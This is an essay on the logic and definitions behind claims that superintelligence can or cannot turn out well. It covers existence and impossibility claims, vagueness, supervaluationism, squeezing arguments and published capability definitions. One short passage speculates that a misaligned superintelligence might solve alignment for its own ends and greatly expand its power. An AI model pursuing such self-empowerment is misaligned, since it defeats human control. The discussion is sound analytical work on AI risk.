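# Does "superintelligence" need a fixed definition before we argue about whether it can turn out well?

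## The claim in dispute and the words it uses

A superintelligence is, roughly, an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Researchers call such a system aligned if it acts on the goals or values its makers intended. Most of their work concerns the engineering question of how to build an aligned superintelligence. Another question, one of principle, is whether any superintelligence could turn out well at all.

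Arguments on internet forums about whether superintelligence can be aligned in principle tend to follow the same pattern. One person says that an aligned superintelligence is impossible, however long people work on it. Another offers a proof that one is possible, as the writer Roko did in 2024. A third asks what "superintelligence" means in the proof, and whether the first person meant the same thing by it. If nobody can answer, it is unclear whether the proof has refuted the first person's claim.

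Few people explain the phrase "in principle" either. *What do you mean with alignment is solvable in principle*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asks people who claim that alignment is solvable in principle to define each term. It reports that researchers typically assert the claim in one confident sentence, sometimes with a loose analogy. The phrase has at least three readings. It may mean that the description of a thing is free of contradiction, unlike "married bachelor". It may mean that the laws of physics allow the thing, which rules out a perpetual motion machine. Or it may mean that people could make the thing, given enough time and attempts.

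### Four claims

People who argue about whether superintelligence can turn out well may have any of these claims in mind:

- Existence claim: at least one possible superintelligence has good outcomes.
- Universal claim: every possible superintelligence has good outcomes.
- Forecast: the superintelligences that people are likely to build have good outcomes.
- Know-how claim: people know how to build a superintelligence that has good outcomes.

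The same four claims are easy to tell apart when they are about wild mushrooms. Some wild mushrooms are safe to eat, but not all of them are. Whether the ones in a particular walker's basket are safe depends on the wood and the walker. Whether the walker knows how to pick a safe one is a separate question. Proof that edible mushrooms exist is not enough reason to eat the ones in the basket.

A single example, which logicians call a witness, is enough to make the existence claim true. The know-how claim has the same form, but its example must be a method that people already have. The universal claim and the forecast are both generalisations, but the forecast covers a much smaller range of systems.

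One example of a possible superintelligence with bad outcomes would be enough to refute the universal claim. Denying the existence claim means asserting that no possible superintelligence has good outcomes. This impossibility claim is a very broad generalisation, because it covers even designs that nobody will ever think of.

The know-how claim implies the existence claim, but the existence claim implies none of the others. Neither the forecast nor the know-how claim implies the other. Builders might succeed by luck without knowing what they were doing, or some might know how to build a safe system while careless competitors built an unsafe one. If no superintelligence of any kind is possible, the impossibility claim and the universal claim are both true, but only in the empty way that "no unicorn is friendly" is true. People who call aligned superintelligence impossible presumably mean that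 superintelligence is possible and that all of it is bad.

### What the pessimists assert

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are probably the best-known pessimists about AI. Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied alignment for two decades, and Soares is its president. Their own texts make clear that they are not claiming superintelligence cannot turn out well, although the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, sounds like that claim.

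MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, which Yudkowsky first published in 2022, is a long list of reasons to expect disaster from artificial general intelligence. He writes there that "none of this is about anything being impossible in principle". He thinks that people who had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, full of the simple ideas that work robustly in practice, could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares such ideas to the ReLU, an activation function for neural networks that is just $\max(x, 0)$. For decades most networks used sigmoid activation functions, which are fragile and transmit training signals badly through many layers. The ReLU later did much better, but hardly anyone used it for a long time, even though anyone could have written it down.

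So Yudkowsky accepts a fairly strong version of the existence claim. He also does not claim that alignment would be beyond human science and engineering if people had a century and unlimited retries. His pessimism does not come from a strict standard for "aligned", since he would accept a powerful AI that carries out one decisive engineering task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people. He thinks current techniques are not on course to deliver even that.

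MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) takes the same position. It reports that MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of human extinction above 90% if governments do not respond aggressively. But it also states that MIRI expects there to be "ways in principle" to build AI without the defects of present systems, as a long-term hope. Soares attached a similar condition when he denied the forecast. Asked that question by the host of Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), he answered that building superintelligence soon would be a death sentence if people used "anything remotely like modern methods".

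Yudkowsky's more recent essays also concern practice. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) he calls for an international ban because, he writes, nobody "presently knows how to build safely" a system that far exceeds human intelligence, which denies the know-how claim. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) he says the difficulty is having only one try, and compares it with launching a space probe. NASA's Viking 1 lander worked on Mars for six years, and its engineers had arranged for it to receive software updates by radio. In November 1982 an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could receive no further updates, and NASA never regained contact. Since space probes do sometimes reach Mars and work, the analogy supports a claim about the odds but is a poor fit for a claim of impossibility.

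Kraus (2025), who reviewed the book for Lawfare, quotes a harsher statement from a post of 1 April 2022, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, in which Yudkowsky called survival "unattainable". But he based this on a forecast about people, that humanity is not going to solve the alignment problem, "or even try very hard".

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist and one of the earliest researchers in AI safety, is more likely than Yudkowsky and Soares to hold the impossibility claim itself. The programme notes for *Don't Build Gods*, his interview on The Great Simplification, describe "safe" general superintelligence as a mathematical impossibility. The wording is the programme's, and the notes also use "controllable", which is a different property. Parents cannot control a grown-up daughter, but she may still treat them very well. Even so, an existence proof would bear directly on the view in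 those notes, while it would not affect Yudkowsky and Soares's position.

More hopeful researchers also distinguish what is possible from what people have achieved. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, says, "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn’t mean it’s solved."

Whether alignment is "impossible" or just "very hard" could affect how powerful a misaligned superintelligence becomes. *Alignment being impossible might be better than it being really difficult* makes this speculative argument, presenting it as thinking out loud. If alignment is very hard, a misaligned superintelligence might solve the problem for its own purposes and become far more powerful. If alignment is literally impossible, the superintelligence can't solve it either, and some of its capabilities may stay capped.

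### Conditions, meanings and stipulations

A condition is sufficient for a word if meeting it guarantees that the word applies. It is necessary if the word never applies without it. Being a spaniel is sufficient for being a dog but not necessary, since poodles are dogs too. Being a mammal is necessary for being a dog but not sufficient. A strict definition gives a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. Few people can give one for "dog", but almost everyone readily recognizes a spaniel as a dog.

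MIRI argues that goal-oriented behaviour is not sufficient for superintelligence. The chess program Stockfish pursues a win relentlessly and changes its plans whenever an opponent blocks them, but it is not a superintelligence. MIRI still considers such behaviour very close to necessary, because long and complicated tasks require a system that keeps adapting its plans to obstacles. One can accept or reject that argument without a full definition of "superintelligence" or "goal-oriented behaviour".

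Vagueness and ambiguity are different. A word is vague when it has borderline cases that no fact about usage settles. "Tall" is vague because no dictionary or survey will decide whether a man of 183 centimetres counts as tall. A word is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings, as "bat" does. Asking whether the speaker means the animal or the thing you hit a ball with clears up the ambiguity, but no such question would settle the borderline cases of "tall".

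Vagueness and ambiguity both turn up in talk about AI. In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that there was no exact day when chess programs began to play at human level, though they had done so by the time they could crush the world champion. "Human level" is vague in this sense. "General intelligence" is ambiguous, because a speaker might mean several things by it. The meanings they list include whatever mix of abilities led to human civilisation, the stage at which people argue in earnest over whether AI or humans are smarter, and the stage at which that argument has stopped. They mostly avoid the term for this reason. "Superintelligence" is certainly vague, since any rough account of it relies on phrases like "far more" and "nearly all". If it is also ambiguous, two people can argue about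 it at length without contradicting each other, because they mean different things by it.

An admissible meaning of a vague word is a precise meaning that fits how competent speakers use the word. When "tall" is applied to adult men, thresholds of 185 and 188 centimetres are both admissible, but 120 is not, because anyone who used it would have misunderstood the word. A man of 210 centimetres is tall on every admissible meaning and a man of 150 is tall on none, so the choice of threshold matters only for men in between.

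A stipulation is a meaning that a speaker sets rather than takes from usage. For example, a car-hire contract may define "day" as each 24-hour period, or part of one, counted from collection. A customer who returns the car after 25 hours then owes for two days, even if people don't ordinarily use "day" that way.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, begins his 2025 series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* by defining his terms. He calls an AI superintelligent if it is far better than any human expert at almost all cognitive tasks, excluding those, like tic-tac-toe, that leave no room to be far better. A "minimal superintelligence" only just meets this standard. People have solved the alignment problem if they have built superintelligent agents, become able to safely draw out those agents' main beneficial capabilities, gained access to the main benefits of superintelligence,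 and avoided losing control to AIs that seek power against their makers' intentions. They have "avoided" the problem if they never build such agents, and "handled" it if they build them without losing control but cannot safely draw out those main capabilities.

These stipulations make Carlsmith's claim precise, but some of them differ from what a casual reader would expect. On his definition, people could solve the problem and fail on it later, which he admits sounds strange. They could also solve it and watch a totalitarian regime put the technology to terrible use. Proving that a superintelligence is aligned therefore doesn't prove that it will have good outcomes, or vice versa.

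A stipulated definition cannot be false, but people who forget that they have stipulated one usually end up equivocating, which means using a word in two meanings within an argument that needs a single meaning. An example is the argument that pharmacies commit crimes because they sell drugs and selling drugs is a crime. Both premises are true only if "drugs" means medicines in the first and illegal drugs in the second.

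A reader's comment under *Top 10 most compelling arguments against superintelligent AI* comes close to the same mistake. The commenter believes that the dominant superintelligent AI will "by definition" excel at everything, including philosophy and enlightenment, and will therefore identify with humanity and protect it. The commenter calls this a "sleight-of-hand belief". Anyone may reserve the word "superintelligent" for enlightened systems, but the conclusion then applies only to those systems. It doesn't reassure people who worry about a system that far surpasses them at science, engineering and strategy.

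### Proving that something exists without finding it

Proofs of the existence claim seldom include instructions for building the thing. That alone is no objection to them, because mathematicians have long accepted nonconstructive proofs, which show that something exists without showing how to find or build it. The standard example uses irrational numbers, which are numbers such as the square root of 2 that are not a ratio of two whole numbers. It proves that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can give a rational result.

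Consider $\sqrt{2}^{\sqrt{2}}$. It is either rational or irrational. If it is rational, the search is over, since $\sqrt{2}$ raised to the power $\sqrt{2}$ is the example wanted. If it is irrational, raise it to the power $\sqrt{2}$ once more:

$$\left(\sqrt{2}^{\sqrt{2}}\right)^{\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{2}^{\,\sqrt{2}\cdot\sqrt{2}} = \sqrt{2}^{\,2} = 2.$$

The result is 2, which is rational, and both the base and the exponent are irrational. One of the two pairs is therefore a witness, but the proof doesn't show which. (A much harder theorem from the 1930s shows that $\sqrt{2}^{\sqrt{2}}$ is irrational, so the second pair is the witness.) A constructive proof uses the fact that $\sqrt{2}$ raised to the power $\log_2 9$ is 3. The exponent $\log_2 9$ is irrational, because otherwise a positive integer power of 2, which is even, would equal a positive integer power of 9, which is odd.

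The nonconstructive proof works because "irrational" has an exact definition that a mathematician can check both candidates against. Nobody has a definition like that for "superintelligence", and people draw opposite conclusions from this.

Some hold that a claim about superintelligence has no definite meaning until the speaker defines the word. On this view, a proof offered before then can neither establish nor refute the claim, because nobody can tell whether the proof and the claim are about the same thing.

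Others hold that people can reason soundly about something they can recognise but not define. Yudkowsky and Soares's *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?* uses the comparison of a forest fire, which burns those caught in it whether or not they understand the chemistry. On this view, an argument needs to define "superintelligence" only as precisely as its own steps require.

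## How much of a definition each kind of proof needs

Let $S$ stand for "is superintelligent", let $G$ stand for "has good outcomes", and let $x$ range over all possible systems. The existence claim is that there is an $x$ that is $S$ and $G$. The impossibility claim is that every $x$ that is $S$ is not $G$. In symbols:

$$\exists x\,\big(S(x) \wedge G(x)\big) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \forall x\,\big(S(x) \rightarrow \neg G(x)\big).$$

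Each claim negates the other, so proving one refutes the other, as long as both sides use $S$ and $G$ in the same way. But the two proofs need different information about $S$, and neither needs a full definition.

### Sufficient and necessary conditions

Since one witness is enough to make the existence claim true, a proof of it can start from a sufficient condition for superintelligence, $P$:

1. Every system that is $P$ is $S$.
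2. Some system is $P$ and $G$.
3. Therefore some system is $S$ and $G$.

$P$ could be "does every intellectual task far better than all of humanity working together". Almost everyone would call such a system superintelligent. If one such system leads to good outcomes, the existence claim is true, whether or not weaker systems also count as superintelligent.

An impossibility proof has to cover every superintelligence, so it starts from a necessary condition, $N$:

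1. Every system that is $S$ is $N$.
2. No system that is $N$ is $G$.
3. Therefore no system that is $S$ is $G$.

$N$ could be "makes better plans than any human". Some systems that meet this condition may not be superintelligent. This doesn't weaken the argument, because by the second premise those systems turn out badly too.

The philosopher Kit Fine (1975), in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic*, made up a word that shows how much such conditions can prove. A whole number is "nice" if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13, which leaves 13, 14 and 15 undecided. We can still prove that some nice number is prime, because 17 is both, and that no nice number has a single digit, because every nice number is at least 13. The undecided cases matter only for claims that depend on them, such as "some nice number below 20 is a multiple of 7", which is true only if 14 is nice.

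According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* entry, Gottlob Frege, one of the founders of modern logic, thought vagueness came from negligence: people give a word a necessary condition and a sufficient condition, but never a condition that is both. "Superintelligence" probably lacks such a condition too, but that doesn't prevent a proof, because each kind of proof uses only one of the two conditions.

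Choosing a condition that everybody accepts makes the rest of the proof harder. The more demanding $P$ is, the fewer people will dispute that it is sufficient, but the harder it becomes to show that something meets it and is good. $N$ is easier to accept the less demanding it is, but then the second premise, that nothing meeting $N$ has good outcomes, covers more things and is harder to defend. Everyone may accept that a superintelligence must be able to store information, but a library catalogue also stores information and has good outcomes, so the second premise is false. Impossibility arguments that use theorems about computer programs also start from a very general condition, so most of the difficulty lies in their second premise.

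The same pattern holds for "good". An existence proof needs a condition that is sufficient for a good outcome, while an impossibility proof needs one that is necessary, such as humanity's survival, and must show that every system that is $N$ prevents it.

People can easily use the wrong kind of condition. This argument, for example, is invalid:

1. Every system that is $S$ is $N$.
2. Some system that is $N$ is $G$.
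3. Therefore some system that is $S$ is $G$.

Every penguin is a bird, and some birds fly, but it doesn't follow that some penguins fly, because the birds that fly may all be other species. Likewise, every superintelligence processes information, and some things that process information are harmless, but the harmless ones might all be pocket calculators. Showing that the harmless example is itself superintelligent would repair the proof. Another repair is to show that everything meeting the necessary condition $N$ is good, but this is usually hopeless, and it also requires that at least one superintelligence be possible.

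The corresponding mistake in an impossibility proof is to use too narrow a definition. Being a penguin is sufficient for being a bird, but the fact that no penguin flies doesn't show that no bird does. Similarly, a proof that every system surpassing all of humanity at everything would be a disaster does not cover a system that surpasses humanity at nearly everything.

Suppose one person offers a valid existence proof from $P$, a sufficient condition for superintelligence ($S$), and another offers a valid impossibility proof from $N$, a necessary condition for it. The first person's example satisfies $P$, so it is $S$ and must also satisfy $N$, and it is good ($G$). The second person's proof concludes that nothing satisfying $N$ is good. These conclusions contradict each other, so either a premise is false or the two people mean different things by $S$ or $G$. Checking whether $P$ is sufficient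 for $S$ and whether $N$ is necessary for it is a good way to find out which.

### When several meanings are admissible

Sometimes people can't agree even on a sufficient condition, because the word has several admissible meanings. They can still check whether the claim holds on each meaning. Under supervaluationism, the theory of vagueness that Fine defended in his 1975 paper, a vague statement is true if it is true on every admissible way of making it completely precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither.

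In Fine's examples, "Yul Brynner is bald" is true, "Mick Jagger is bald" is false, and "Herbert is bald" is neither if Herbert is a borderline case. Fine showed that we can't treat "neither" as a third truth value and calculate the truth value of a combined statement from those of its parts. Suppose a blob is on the border between pink and red and is also a borderline case of "small". "The blob is pink and small" is neither true nor false. "The blob is pink and red" also joins two borderline statements, but it is false, because no way of making the words precise lets one blob be both. So we have to make all the words in a statement precise together.

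As a toy example of the test applied to superintelligence, suppose only three systems are possible, and researchers compare each with the best human individual and the best human team on 100 tasks.

| System | Tasks on which it beats the best individual | Tasks on which it beats the best team | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 40 | good |
| B | 100 | 92 | good |
| C | 100 | 100 | bad |

Suppose also that "superintelligent" has three admissible meanings:

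- Individual-90: beats the best individual on at least 90 tasks.
- Team-90: beats the best team on at least 90 tasks.
- Team-100: beats the best team on all 100 tasks.

Under individual-90, all three systems are superintelligent, and the existence claim is true because A and B are good. Under team-90, only B and C qualify, and the claim is still true because B is good. Under team-100, only C qualifies, and the claim is false because C is bad. By the supervaluationist's rule, the existence claim and the impossibility claim are therefore both neither true nor false. An optimist and a pessimist could each point to a reasonable meaning under which they are right.

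Subvaluationism, a more permissive rule, counts a statement as true if it is true on at least one admissible meaning and false if it is false on at least one. The existence claim would then be both true and false. That is a poor way to settle an argument, because both sides could claim to be right.

If we add a system D that beats both the best individual and the best team on all 100 tasks and has a good outcome, the existence claim becomes true on all three meanings. Checking team-100 is enough, because any system that meets team-100 also meets team-90, and any system that meets team-90 also meets individual-90 (assuming that the best team is at least as good as the best individual). When meanings are nested like this, an existence proof only has to work on the strictest one, but an impossibility proof has to work on the loosest, which here means showing that every system that beats the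 best individual on 90 tasks has a bad outcome.

Sometimes neither of two meanings of "superintelligence" implies the other. Suppose the admissible meanings are "beats the best individuals on at least 90 tasks" and "works at least 10 times faster than a team". System E beats the best individuals on 95 tasks and works 3 times faster than a team, while system F beats them on only 80 tasks but works 12 times faster. Both have good outcomes. E is a superintelligence only on the task meaning, and F only on the speed meaning. The claim that there is a good superintelligence is true on each meaning, so a supervaluationist counts it as true, even though no single system makes it true on both.

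Under supervaluationism, a statement that something exists can be true although no instance of it is true, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* entry explains. Critics like this feature of the theory least. In our example, "There is a good superintelligence" is true, but "E is a good superintelligence" and "F is a good superintelligence" are neither true nor false. In the proof about irrational numbers, one of the two pairs is definitely the witness and the reader just hasn't learnt which, whereas here there is no further fact to learn about whether E or F is the good superintelligence.

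Supervaluationists reply that critics conflate two statements. It can be true that some system is a good superintelligence even if there is no particular system of which this is true. Fine accepted the same result for baldness. It is true that for some number $n$ a man with $n$ hairs is bald and a man with $n+1$ hairs is not, but the number depends on which precise meaning "bald" is given. The philosopher Rosanna Keefe admits that such results are counterintuitive but defends them by arguing that the theory as a whole does better than its rivals.

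Michael Tye has objected that a sentence isn't true just because it would be true if somebody made its words precise. In an argument with a particular opponent, this matters less than it seems to. If the existence claim is true on every admissible meaning, it is true on whichever one the opponent has in mind, so the opponent's denial is false. E and F together refute a pessimist who takes "superintelligence" to mean 90 tasks and one who takes it to mean tenfold speed, but not one who requires both, since neither system has both. If the combined meaning is also admissible, the existence claim isn't true on every admissible meaning.

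"Admissible" is vague too, as Fine recognized, so it is safest to include every meaning that is arguably admissible. Including extra meanings makes a proof harder to find, but it can't make the proof unsound, because a claim that is true on every meaning in a list is also true on every meaning in a shorter list drawn from it.

Fine himself later gave up supervaluationism. He wanted to deny that a row of men running from completely bald to very hairy has a sharp line between any man and his neighbour. Supervaluationism does not allow this, because every precise meaning of "bald" puts a line somewhere, and he came to find that position "extraordinary and quite counter-intuitive". His change of mind makes it risky to rest a proof on shifting witnesses like E and F. It affects a proof that uses D much less, because D meets all three meanings and nobody needs a theory of borderline cases to see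 that it is a good superintelligence.

### Pinning a word between two exact ones

Occasionally an informal word turns out to have an exact boundary that nobody set. The best-known argument for such a boundary is about logic, and *On the methodology of informal rigour* (2021) traces it to a 1967 paper by the logician and philosopher of mathematics Georg Kreisel. According to *From foundations to applications* (2026), the philosopher Hartry Field seems to have given this kind of argument its present name, "squeezing argument".

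Peter Smith (2010), in *Squeezing arguments*, sets out the general scheme. Take an informal concept $I$, and find an exact concept $P$ that is clearly sufficient for it and an exact concept $N$ that is clearly necessary for it. Then prove that everything that is $N$ is also $P$. The three concepts now form a circle:

$$P \Rightarrow I \Rightarrow N \Rightarrow P.$$

They must therefore apply to exactly the same things, and $I$ has no borderline cases left.

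Kreisel's informal concept was validity in first-order logic, the logic of words like "and", "not", "all" and "some". Informally, an argument is valid if, however one reinterprets its other words and whatever the world contains, its premises are never true while its conclusion is false. This explanation leaves a good deal open, such as how large a collection of things the world might contain. Smith's version of the proof goes like this:

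1. If an argument has a proof in a standard system of rules, it is informally valid, because each rule preserves truth and a chain of such steps does so too.
2. If an argument is informally valid, it has no counterexample in the whole numbers. "Some pets are dogs, and some pets are cats, so some dogs are cats" does have one: read "pet" as "number", "dog" as "even number" and "cat" as "odd number".
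3. If an argument has no counterexample in the whole numbers, it has a proof in the standard system. This follows from the usual proof of the completeness theorem, which Kurt Gödel first established.

So the informal explanation, loose as it is, picks out exactly the arguments that have a formal proof.

Most words don't allow this. Smith's example is "tall", applied to men. Being over seven foot is sufficient and being over five foot is necessary, but no theorem shows that every man over five foot is also over seven foot. In the toy example, team-100 is sufficient for superintelligence on all three meanings and individual-90 is necessary. To squeeze the word, we would have to show that every system that meets individual-90 also meets team-100, but system A meets the first and falls far short of the second.

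But we can settle the existence claim without settling what the word means. With D in the list, the claim is true on both the loosest meaning and the strictest, even though A is still a borderline superintelligence. In general, when the meanings are nested, it is enough to show that if some good system meets the loosest, then some good system (perhaps a different one) meets the strictest. The claim is then either true on every meaning or false on every meaning.

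Tim Chow (2016), in *Counterfactuals in relative computability theory*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, objected that a squeezing argument isn't entirely mathematical. Mathematicians can prove that $N$ implies $P$, but a reader has to be willing to affirm the steps that tie the informal concept to $P$ and $N$. *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis* (2026) similarly holds that we can propose a match between an intuitive notion and a formal one as a thesis but can't prove it as a theorem.

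Smith had already replied to the broader complaint that nobody can prove results about an informal concept. Textbooks contain a theorem that some computable functions are not primitive recursive. A function is computable, informally, if a person could work out its values by following simple rules step by step. It is primitive recursive, roughly, if a program can compute it using only loops whose number of repetitions is known before they start. List the programs for such functions that take one number as input, and call the functions $f_0, f_1, f_2$ and so on. Then define

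$$d(n) = f_n(n) + 1.$$

Anyone can compute $d(n)$ by finding the program for $f_n$, running it on $n$ and adding 1. But $d$ differs from every function in the list, because it differs from $f_n$ at $n$. So $d$ is computable but not primitive recursive.

This is an existence proof from a sufficient condition, and it needs no definition of "computable", because an explicit recipe is obviously enough. Chow is right that the reader still has to grant that the recipe is enough. The reader of a proof about superintelligence likewise has to grant that $P$ is sufficient for superintelligence, which is much more controversial unless $P$ is very demanding. Anyone making the argument should therefore state that premise openly and defend it.

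Smith doesn't think Kreisel's argument captures the "intuitive" notion of validity, because he doubts that there is a single one. People have no settled view, for example, on whether "the cup contains some water, so it contains some H₂O molecules" is valid. They first have to sharpen their idea of validity, which they could reasonably do in more than one way. Kreisel's argument shows that once they have sharpened it partway, they needn't sharpen it further. Similarly, people would first have to decide whether "superintelligence" is about breadth, speed or something else, but a good argument might then not need an exact threshold.

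### Replacing the word with a capability level

People can also stop using the word "superintelligence". They can instead choose a scale of capability and ask whether there is a good system at level $k$ or above, and up to what $k$ anyone can show this. In the toy example, a system's level could be the number of tasks on which it beats the best team. With only A, B and C, there is a good system at level $k$ or above for every $k$ up to 92, because of B, but not for any higher $k$. With D added, there is one for every $k$ up to 100.

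If there is a good system at level 80 or above, then there is one at level 60 or above, since the same system qualifies. So an existence proof at one level covers all lower levels. An impossibility proof covers all higher levels, so if no system at level 80 or above is good, then none at level 90 or above is good. Suppose an optimist proves that there is a good system at level 60 or above, and a pessimist proves that there is none at level 95 or above. Their results are compatible, though they would seem to contradict each other if the only question were whether "superintelligence" can turn out well. They leave open whether there is a good system at any level from 61 to 94.

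The optimist can then reintroduce the word "superintelligent" by arguing that reaching level 60 is enough to qualify under every admissible meaning. A pessimist who disagrees can name a higher level. This is more honest than stipulating that superintelligence begins at level 60 and declaring the existence claim proved, because the stipulation would only replace the original question with a different one.

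A scale has to suit the dispute. A 100-task scale gives D the same level as a system that can do vastly more, so a pessimist worried about the more capable system will want harder tasks. Counting tasks also gives them equal weight, although a pessimist may care much more about strategy than about crosswords. Sometimes a single number isn't enough. E and F call for a number of tasks $t$ and a speed $s$, measured in multiples of a team's speed, and the question is whether a good system reaches both. E shows that one does for any $t$ up to 95 and $s$ up to 3, and F shows the same for any $t$ up to 80 and $s$ up to 12. Neither shows it for 90 tasks at ten times a team's speed.

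## Choosing a meaning of "superintelligence" that both sides accept

Most people who argue about superintelligence borrow a published definition instead of building their own scale. The published definitions differ in whom the system has to beat, at which tasks and by how much. They also differ in the least impressive system that qualifies. This matters a great deal for the existence claim, because one example is enough to prove it and anyone trying to do so will choose the easiest one.

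The existence claim is trivial under some definitions, because a harmless everyday program or the wording itself settles it. Other definitions make it substantial, because somebody has to describe an example and argue that it would turn out well. That argument is hard to make when the example has to be so capable that people have little idea how it would behave.

### Better than any person

The oldest definition still in use comes from the mathematician I. J. Good (1965). In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The machine has to outperform every individual person at every intellectual activity, but Good did not quantify "far".

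Nobody reads Good's definition literally. If we did, nothing would qualify, because no machine can far surpass a careful child at tic-tac-toe, the kind of game that Carlsmith's definition exempts. The impossibility claim would then be true, but only because no machine could meet the definition.

Nick Bostrom (2014) quotes the rest of Good's passage in *Superintelligence*. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still. He concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good would not have needed to add this condition if his definition already included docility. Optimists and pessimists can both use his term because it leaves open whether such a machine would turn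 out well.

Bostrom, a philosopher, has defined "superintelligence" at least twice. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. Companies and the scientific community can do things that no individual can, but he excluded them, partly because nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community.

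The definition most people repeat is Bostrom's from 2014, which *AI as IA* (2025) quotes. A mind is superintelligent if it "greatly exceeds" human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest". Bostrom offers this "tentatively" and says it leaves open how the system works and whether it is conscious. "Virtually all" allows for exceptions such as tic-tac-toe, which people can already play perfectly. But "humans" might mean the best individuals, as in his 1998 definition, or people working together.

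Bostrom also describes three forms that a superintelligence could take. It could think like a person but much faster, consist of many smaller minds working together, or think in ways that people can't. The least demanding example is probably of the second form, a large, fast, well-organised team of AIs, each about as clever as a human expert. The existence claim is substantial on this definition because it needs an argument that such a team would behave well, but the team's members needn't be stranger than people.

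Yampolskiy, who may hold the impossibility claim, uses "superintelligence" more broadly. In *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) he argues that an artificial general intelligence (AGI) could take all three of Bostrom's forms, so AGI and superintelligence are the same. He doesn't count humans as general intelligences, because they have only some of the abilities an AGI would have. If he does hold the impossibility claim and uses the word in this sense, the claim covers every AGI, and one AGI with good outcomes would refute it.

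*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a well-known survey of AI experts that used a looser wording, asking about machines that greatly surpass "every human in most professions". A machine could do poorly in two out of five professions and still meet this definition. A separate question covered whether the long-run effect on humanity would be good or bad, so this wording is also neutral about outcomes.

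### Better by how much?

"Far" and "greatly" are vague, and some researchers have tried to do without them. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) ranks AI systems on levels from 0 to 5. A level 2 system does at least as well as the median skilled adult, a level 3 system at least as well as the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and a level 4 system at least as well as the 99th. A level 5 system outperforms every human. It is "superhuman narrow AI" if it does so on one task, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, and artificial superintelligence (ASI) if it does so on a wide range of non-physical tasks.

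Level 5 requires no particular margin, even though its percentages look more exact than "greatly". A system slightly better than the best specialist at each of most tasks would reach it, which makes this the least demanding of the serious general definitions. The existence claim is still substantial, since nobody can point to such a system and observe how it turns out. Morris and colleagues also leave open which tasks count and what share of them a system must master. They expect the share to be very high but probably below 100%.

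*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) does specify a margin. It groups test tasks into families and compares the AI with a team of experts on each family. The margin is the AI's average lead divided by the standard error of that lead, and the suggested pass mark is 2. At the top level the AI has to pass in every family.

This margin measures how sure the testers can be that the AI is ahead, not how far ahead it is. Suppose an AI leads the experts by 1 point on average, and the lead varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 25 tasks in the family, the standard error is $10/\sqrt{25} = 2$, so the margin is 0.5 and the AI fails. With 900 tasks, the standard error falls to $10/\sqrt{900} = 1/3$, so the margin rises to 3 and the AI passes with the same 1-point lead.

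The scale's top level also requires sustained self-improvement. An optimist therefore couldn't cite even a very capable system as an example of superintelligence if its makers had, for safety, prevented it from improving itself further.

### A score that leaves people out

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define intelligence without comparing anything with humans. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they start from the idea that intelligence is an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They turn this into a score:

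$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}.$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and picks the next action.
- $\mu$ is an environment, such as a game or a puzzle. It answers each action with something for the agent to observe and a reward between 0 and 1.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
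- $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment $\mu$.
- $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, $2^{-K(\mu)}$.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$, the sum of these weighted rewards, is the agent's intelligence.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has a very low score, because chess has a small weight and Deep Blue is useless at everything else. A simple program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward scores higher, because it gets some reward in a great many environments.

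The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, so Legg and Hutter have to fix a "reference machine", which is roughly a choice of programming language. Suppose that only two environments matter, a maze and a card game. On one reference machine the maze takes 3 bits to describe and the card game 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Agent X earns 0.8 in the maze and 0.2 in the card game, and agent Y earns the reverse. Their scores are

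$$\Upsilon(X) = \frac{0.8}{8} + \frac{0.2}{32} \approx 0.106 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Upsilon(Y) = \frac{0.2}{8} + \frac{0.8}{32} = 0.05.$$

On a second machine, whose built-in commands suit card games, the card game takes 3 bits and the maze takes 5. Y now scores 0.106 and X scores 0.05. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that rankings can change this way, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine is simple.

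Jan Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proved that without such a restriction the effect can be as large as you like. For any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score very close to the maximum. In the case of the idle agent, the machine has a very short description of an environment that behaves normally while the agent does nothing, but gives no further reward once it acts. Because the description is so short, this environment carries almost all the weight, and an agent can gain almost nothing by acting.

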